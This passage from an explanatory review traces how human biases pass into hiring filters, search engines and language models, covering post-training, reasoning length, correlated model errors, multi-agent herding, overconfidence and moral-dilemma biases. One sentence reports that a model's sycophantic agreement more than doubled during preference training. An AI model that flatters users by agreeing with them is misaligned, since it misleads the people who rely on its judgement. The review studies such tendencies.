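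These results are compatible with those of Tice and colleagues, who selected training text by what it described. The 25 models mostly learned from different selections of web text and other human writing, all of which probably contained the same stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues also found that models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words occurred together more often in the training text. This correlation is consistent with transmission from human writing but does not prove it.

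### How post-training can still reverse a bias

Cho and Koshiyama's finding that post-training can reverse the sign of a model's score seems to contradict the idea that biases come from pretraining, but the two studies made different comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues compared tuned models with one another, while Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after post-training. An invented example shows how both results can be true:

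| | Bias before post-training | After procedure 1 | After procedure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | −10 | +20 | +22 |
| Base model B | +10 | +40 | +42 |

Finished models that share a base model have similar biases, because the two procedures have nearly the same effect. But either procedure reverses model A's bias, and comparing only the finished models would not reveal this large shift.

The studies also covered different amounts of post-training. Itzhak and colleagues varied only the instruction data. Cho and Koshiyama's chat models had been through their companies' full post-training, which can include preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. There is evidence that preference training can create a bias. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic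 agreement more than doubled during preference training. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), a larger OLMo model's bias towards harmless options stayed flat through instruction tuning and then jumped during preference training. A related model whose preference data concerned the quality of reasoning didn't develop the bias, so the content of the data seems to matter more than the stage itself.

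Instruction tuning may have larger effects than the swap between Tulu-2 and Flan suggests. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the higher expected payoff and were hardly affected by order or by whether the wording emphasised gains or losses, while conversational models were strongly affected by both. The reasoning and conversational versions of Olmo-3-7B differed in this way despite sharing a base model. Ge and colleagues saw no systematic effect of later training stages, so they suspect that the first stage, instruction tuning, caused the difference. Training on worked reasoning may change a model far more than replacing one collection of ordinary instructions with another.

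*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) proposes a way to reconcile the two positions. Pretraining would build a mechanism through which cues in a prompt sway the answer, and post-training would adjust its strength, so a bias can originate in pretraining and still change in size during post-training. In 12 of 13 tests, the final stage of post-training made models more susceptible to such cues.

Neither main study can fully separate the influence of the base model from that of post-training. The Qwen and Llama families, whose scores shifted in opposite directions, differed in both. Applying Meta's full post-training procedure to a Qwen base model, and Alibaba's to a Llama base model, would show whether the base model or the post-training determines the direction of the shift.

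### Whether longer thought removes a bias

Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer. If hasty judgement causes biases, as some psychologists believe of people, more thought should weaken them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short scenarios covering six biases. The study put them to seven models from four companies, in 12,350 requests. The reasoning models ran with limits of up to 8,192 tokens of thought, but the limits controlled their thinking poorly:

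| Model | Average tokens used, thinking off | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | Not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Kraishan therefore analysed the tokens the models actually used. Each bias score was the shift in a model's answer between the neutral and loaded prompts, as a share of the answer scale. The reasoning models' biases, ignoring direction, were on average 0.031 larger than those of the same or related models without thinking. The 95% interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so the difference could be due to chance, but thinking is unlikely to have reduced bias substantially in these scenarios. No model's bias reliably shrank as it thought for longer.

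Only anchoring went in the human direction (+0.163). Framing was reliably reversed (−0.336). Loss aversion had the largest reversal (−0.586), but results varied too much across its five scenarios to establish that the reversal was real. The older models in the cross-tuning study had positive average framing scores on scenarios from the same collection. Kraishan suggests that heavier preference training may have pushed newer models past neutral and into the opposite bias, but the study didn't test this.

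The loss aversion result also shows a problem with the measure. Kraishan notes that someone who simply maximised the expected payoff would show the same reversal. If so, the reversal is correct, and a model that reasoned its way to it would be scored as more biased. The overall average could then hide an improvement in judgement.

Longer reasoning didn't reduce anchoring, even though the anchor should have no influence on the answer. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt lowered the average anchoring score by 0.015, or about 9%. The reduction appeared in all five scenarios but was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

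Other research on anchoring has had mixed results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models and one that found anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step. The type of task may explain part of the difference. A model can calculate the answer to the gambles that Ge and colleagues used, but not how much equipment a manager should allocate. Reasoning also reduced the effect of answer order in multiple-choice tests, where the model could work out the right option.

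Training a model to reason is also different from letting a trained model think for longer. Kraishan turned thinking on and off in Claude and GPT-5.1 without changing the models, so these comparisons test only the effect of longer thinking. They gave no sign that it removes a bias left by training, but GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens on average, only a few sentences, so much longer deliberation remains untested.

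## How biased machines differ from biased people

The table below compares the nine cases, from hiring filters to the cross-tuning experiment. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that a human bias caused the machine's bias.

| Case | Bias | Human source | Route | What the output showed | Evidence of transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | Excessive selectivity | Employers' beliefs and recruiters' past choices | Programmed filters and training labels | Rejection of suitable applicants | Strong for the route, but some strict rules may be deliberate |
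| Network judging faces | Seeing sadness | 50 people with a 3-point tilt | Training labels | A 15-point tilt | Strong: true labels nearly removed it |
| Prognosis after cardiac arrest | Pessimism | Doctors' decisions to withdraw life support | Recorded deaths used as labels | Lower predicted chances of waking | Good in research models, but the size is unknown |
| Language models' forecasts | Optimism | Hopeful writing and raters' preferences | Pretraining and post-training | Too much "yes", with little clear optimism | Weak |
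| Hurricane risk models | Recent-event bias | Four scientists and RMS staff | A storm rate that people chose | Modelled losses up by 40% in Florida | Strong for the route, but the judgement may have been partly sound |
| Language models' stock forecasts | Recent-event bias | Investors' commentary | Pretraining, perhaps post-training | Heavy weight on the latest return | Plausible but untested |
| Search engines | First-item preference | Users' clicks | Training labels | High places for pages that already had them | Strong: correcting the clicks changed the ranking |
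| Language models reading lists | Position bias | People's choices and ratings | Training text and reward models | Preference for the first or last place, depending on the model | Weak, with better evidence for other causes |
| Cross-tuned language models | 32 biases, including framing | Human writing | Pretraining and instruction data | Profiles closer to the base model than to the instructions | Partial for the stage, none for the human source |

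A machine that takes its bias from people applies it more consistently, and to more cases, than a biased person does. The bias may also change in size or direction as it passes from people to the machine, and engineers can test and correct it by methods that don't work on people.

### A copy without the noise

A person who judges the same case twice often gives two different answers. This scatter is noise, and it adds to the harm that bias does:

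$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose a manager's estimates of how many days repairs will take are 5 days too long on average, with a noise of 10 days. Their mean squared error is 5² + 10² = 125. A program that learns the manager's average answer for each kind of repair, and always gives it, copies the whole bias but has no noise. Its mean squared error is 25, so it is much more accurate than the manager.

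The program's advantage nearly disappears when errors are summed over many repairs. Over 1,000 repairs, the manager's random errors mostly cancel, and the total is 5,000 days too long, give or take 300. The program's total is also 5,000 days too long. The program therefore helps a customer waiting for one repair but offers almost no benefit to a company planning a year's work.

The individual errors also differ in direction. If the manager's errors follow a bell curve, about 31% of the manager's estimates are too short, while all of the program's are too long. Noise can therefore let some people escape a bias, as when suitable applicants got an interview because they happened to get a lenient recruiter. A strict program gives the same applicant the same answer every time.

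Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether such copies beat the people they imitate. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read the personality test results of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scores that came as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. The fitting didn't use the patients' real diagnoses. Goldberg then compared everyone's ratings with those diagnoses:

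| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Best possible weights for the 11 scores | 0.46 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

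An equation from earlier research shows where the advantage comes from:

$$r_{\text{psychologist}} = G\,R_e\,R_s + N \qquad\qquad r_{\text{model}} = G\,R_e$$

*R<sub>e</sub>* is the accuracy of the best possible weights (0.46), and *G* is the correlation between the ratings from those weights and the ratings from the psychologist's own weights (0.68 on average). *R<sub>s</sub>* measures how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the weighted sum (0.77). *N* is the accuracy the psychologist gains from sound reasoning that a weighted sum can't express, about 0.05 on average. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist's is 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.29, close to the observed 0.28. Departing from their own formula lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07, more than the 0.05 they gained from subtler reasoning.

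But the models kept the psychologists' mistaken weights. Removing the inconsistency raised the correlation by only 0.03, while the right weights would have raised it by a further 0.15. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that if judges share misconceptions about which information matters, a program that simulates them will use the same poor strategy.

The study can't show what happens to a bias in one direction, because a correlation doesn't change when every rating shifts by the same amount. A psychologist who rated every patient two steps too psychotic would have had the same score. The study is good evidence that copying removes noise, but the claim that a constant bias survives rests on the arithmetic above. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes argues more generally that simple weighted sums predict numerical outcomes, such as students' grades, better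 than expert intuition does, even when the weights come from simulating a judge.

A language model that copies human judgement is less consistent than a weighted sum. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the same questions five more times, and fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Much of a language model's inconsistency comes from wording, while a person's also comes from tiredness or distraction. A user who repeats a question word for word may get the same answer and wrongly conclude that the model is reliable.

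### One system in many places

Goldberg's table also shows that the average of all 29 psychologists' judgments was more accurate than the typical model. Averaging removes noise and cancels the part of the bias that the psychologists don't share, as when one gives a test score too much weight and another too little. A single program used in 29 clinics has the same bias in each one, so its errors don't cancel in this way.

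Using several different programs would restore the variety if their errors were independent. For *k* forecasters whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of *r* with one another, the variance of the average error, as a share of one forecaster's, is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

In Spiro's test of three models on questions from a forecasting site, the correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77. At that level, averaging the three models' forecasts removes only 15% of the error variance. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among people. At 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would remove 53%.

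That comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If all forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though none of them was biased. The human range also comes from a different study, which used different questions. The models did share one clear bias, a lean towards "yes", which averaging their forecasts would not remove.

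Such errors could spread if many people consult the same models. Spiro looked for this in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. Human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than expected from their movement towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and the forecasters on the site are unusually skilled, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users.

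Multiple-choice questions show shared mistakes more clearly because two models can choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing an old model with a better one may therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones more like those of other models.

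Kim and colleagues' result shows that using different models adds less variety than it seems to. It doesn't show that models are more alike than people are, because people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers, and the study didn't measure how often they do.

Shared errors matter in practice when users ask several models and take the most common answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Weak models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but shared errors kept the stronger models from outvoting them.

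Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, the share of applicants without any interview would be

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms used the same model and it always gave the same ranking, the figure would be 75%.

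High agreement doesn't by itself prove bias, because 20 perfect recruiters would also reject the same 75% of applicants. The harm comes from shared mistakes, because an applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects then gains little by applying elsewhere.

### When the agents watch one another

Models can also become more alike by responding to one another's choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues adapted the Music Lab, a well-known 2006 experiment with people. Visitors to the Music Lab website listened to unknown songs and could download them. Only some visitors saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

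Hashemi and colleagues replaced the visitors with 168,480 agents, each a language model playing a person with a given age, country and taste in music. An agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each of 13 models was used for one group of 1,440 agents, who chose without seeing others' recommendations, and 16 groups of 720, who saw how many times earlier agents had recommended each song. Half of these 16 groups saw the songs in random order, and the other half saw the most recommended songs first.

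Every model's recommendations shifted away from what its agents chose independently when they could see the numbers. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times as large as among people when the list was in random order, and four times as large when popular songs came first. Models designed to reason before answering shifted less. With popular songs first, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far.

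Early chance differences in song choices had lasting effects. When the most popular songs were listed first, the choices of the first 30 Gemma 3 4B agents almost perfectly predicted those of the other 690 (correlation 0.998). The songs' appeal to agents choosing independently barely predicted those later choices (0.118). Among people who saw download counts without a ranking, the songs' appeal to independent choosers was a better predictor (0.740) than the choices of the first 30 visitors (0.316).

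People also recovered better from a misleading start. Hashemi and colleagues split each group's choices into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. In 15 of the 16 human groups, the later choices were closer to that ranking. The models' later choices were sometimes closer and sometimes farther away, and the change averaged about zero when popular songs came first. The models might still have recovered in longer runs.

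In the human experiment, people listened to songs and chose how many to try, while the AI agents read lyrics and always tried four. Each group of agents also used a single model, so the results may not apply to groups that mix models. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all 13 did the same task.

People strongly preferred songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, whereas most of the models chose about equally from all 48 places. A group of agents can therefore make larger errors than a group of people, even though its members have less position bias. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this, because the error builds up through the counts that agents pass to one another.

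### The same questions for people and models

The only way to tell whether a model is more biased than people is to give both the same questions. Sun and colleagues did this for overconfidence. They generated yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. People got 66% right but estimated 70%, overestimating their accuracy by 4 points. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, overestimated theirs by 20 to 60 points, although the better ones were about as accurate as people.

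The averages don't show how overconfidence changes with certainty. As people became less sure of their answers, their overconfidence shrank, while the models' overconfidence grew. People who were certain of an answer were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 when those models were certain. When people put their chances at 50%, they were right 54% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, when stated confidence fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by about 25 points. At that rate, a model that is right 80% of the time when certain would be right only about 55% of the time when it gives its chances as 90%.

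Sun and colleagues ask whether the models inherited overconfidence from people, but their data show little sign of direct copying. People and models had low confidence on different questions, and the correlation between their average confidence was only 0.08. If the models had learned from human writing when to be confident, their confidence should match people's more closely. Sun and colleagues suggest another cause, that a model cannot detect what was missing from its training data.

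People often judge harm from doing something more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 moral dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to a range of models. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did and usually endorsed inaction.

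Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, used pairs of logically equivalent questions, such as whether to leave a call to help a roommate and whether to stay on it. Someone who would help should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Most of the models leaned towards "no" on both. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

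The two tendencies can make a model look generous. According to 404 Media, people chose the option that helped others about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A test that used only questions where helping meant carrying on as before would make the models look far more altruistic than people. Even though moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, a model makes an error if it changes its advice when only the wording changes.

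The lean towards "no" probably came from training the model to be a chatbot rather than from people's own choices. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no", but the base model and Centaur, a version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, did not. Raters may have preferred cautious replies, but the comparison didn't test the effect of their ratings separately, and it covers only one family of models.

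In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, the lean towards "no" appeared whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, so it is not simply a habit of disagreeing. Models' forecasts show the opposite lean, with too many "yes" answers, so the direction seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested far more models but no people. They gave 45 models 220 kinds of scenario covering eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. Without a human group, these figures can't show which models are more biased than people.

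A high score on that test can also mean that a model is guessing. In one scenario, people laugh as someone enters a room, and the model must judge whether this is good, bad or neither. Knipper and colleagues count both "good" and "bad" as biased, so a model that answered at random would be scored as biased two thirds of the time. On questions of this type, Llama-3.2-1B gave biased answers 79% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 15%. Some of the difference may be due to GPT-4.1's better reading comprehension.

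A single figure for how biased a model is would conceal differences between biases. Most models resisted confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes, and GPT-4.1 gave biased answers to fewer than 1% of the questions testing for it. But GPT-4.1 gave biased answers to 47% of the questions that invited it to guess someone's job from their appearance. More detail in the prompt reduced most biases but increased the tendency to blame people's behaviour on their character.

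A model can also err in the opposite direction from people. In Kraishan's tests, every model did so on average, whatever the limit on its thinking. Adjusting a model's answers on the assumption that it has human biases would therefore make many of them worse.

### Correcting what nobody notices

A machine is easier to test than a person. A recruiter can't forget an application and read it again without the employment gap, but a program can process both versions, and any difference in the result must come from the gap or from chance. Researchers use the same approach when they swap the order of a list for a language model, or train two search engines on the same clicks, one with a correction and one without. Once engineers find the cause of a bias, they can delete a rule or change the labels. The new version can then replace the biased one for every user at once.

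However, finding a bias doesn't guarantee a good correction. In one set of *CogBias* tests on three models, instructions to avoid bias raised average accuracy on framing questions from 18% to 24%, but lowered it from 43% to 22% on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the habit of overvaluing rewards that come soon. The instructions may have suppressed rules of thumb that were giving the right answer.

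*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that cognitive biases are harder to remove from data than social ones. Developers can often reduce a social bias by balancing how groups appear in the data, but cognitive biases pervade ordinary language, and many of the habits behind them are useful. The paper suggests deciding which biases to remove by judging how well each works in practice. This is sensible where outcomes are available, but developers must first know that the bias exists.

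People notice a machine's error most easily when its answer differs from the one they would have given. If they share the machine's bias, the wrong answer looks right to them. The usual accuracy test can also miss the bias, because its reference answers often come from people, who may share it.

The repair estimates show how badly this can go. Suppose a company tests two programs against the estimates of a second manager, who also overestimates by 5 days with a noise of 10. The first program copied the shared bias, and the second gives the true average time for each kind of repair:

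| Program | Squared error against the true times | Squared error against the second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the shared bias | 25 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| Has no bias | 0 | 25 + 100 = 125 |

The company would choose the biased program. More test cases would only make it more confident in the wrong choice.

Asking another language model to check the answers has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, that model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, because it marked some of their correct answers wrong.

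People's beliefs about machines may make the problem worse. *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence*, a review by psychologists, cites research showing that people consider algorithms more objective and neutral than human judges. It also cites evidence that software testers tend to design tests that confirm a program works rather than ones that might expose a fault. A colleague may suspect a habit when a manager's estimates are always too long, but may treat the same estimates from a program as measurements.

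Users can also miss a bias they don't share. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a call has no reason to then ask whether to stay on it. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers behind the moral dilemmas, told Dolan that people's ratings of individual replies can't reliably detect such biases, and that developers need systematic tests for inconsistency.

Asking the question both ways exposes a lean towards "no" even when nobody knows the right answer. It doesn't expose answers that are consistent but wrong, such as overly hopeful forecasts of success and failure that add up to 100%. Finding such errors requires a record of what happened that doesn't depend on the judgement being tested. The company can compare the estimated repair times with how long the finished jobs took, but no such record exists for rejected applicants or patients whose treatment stopped.
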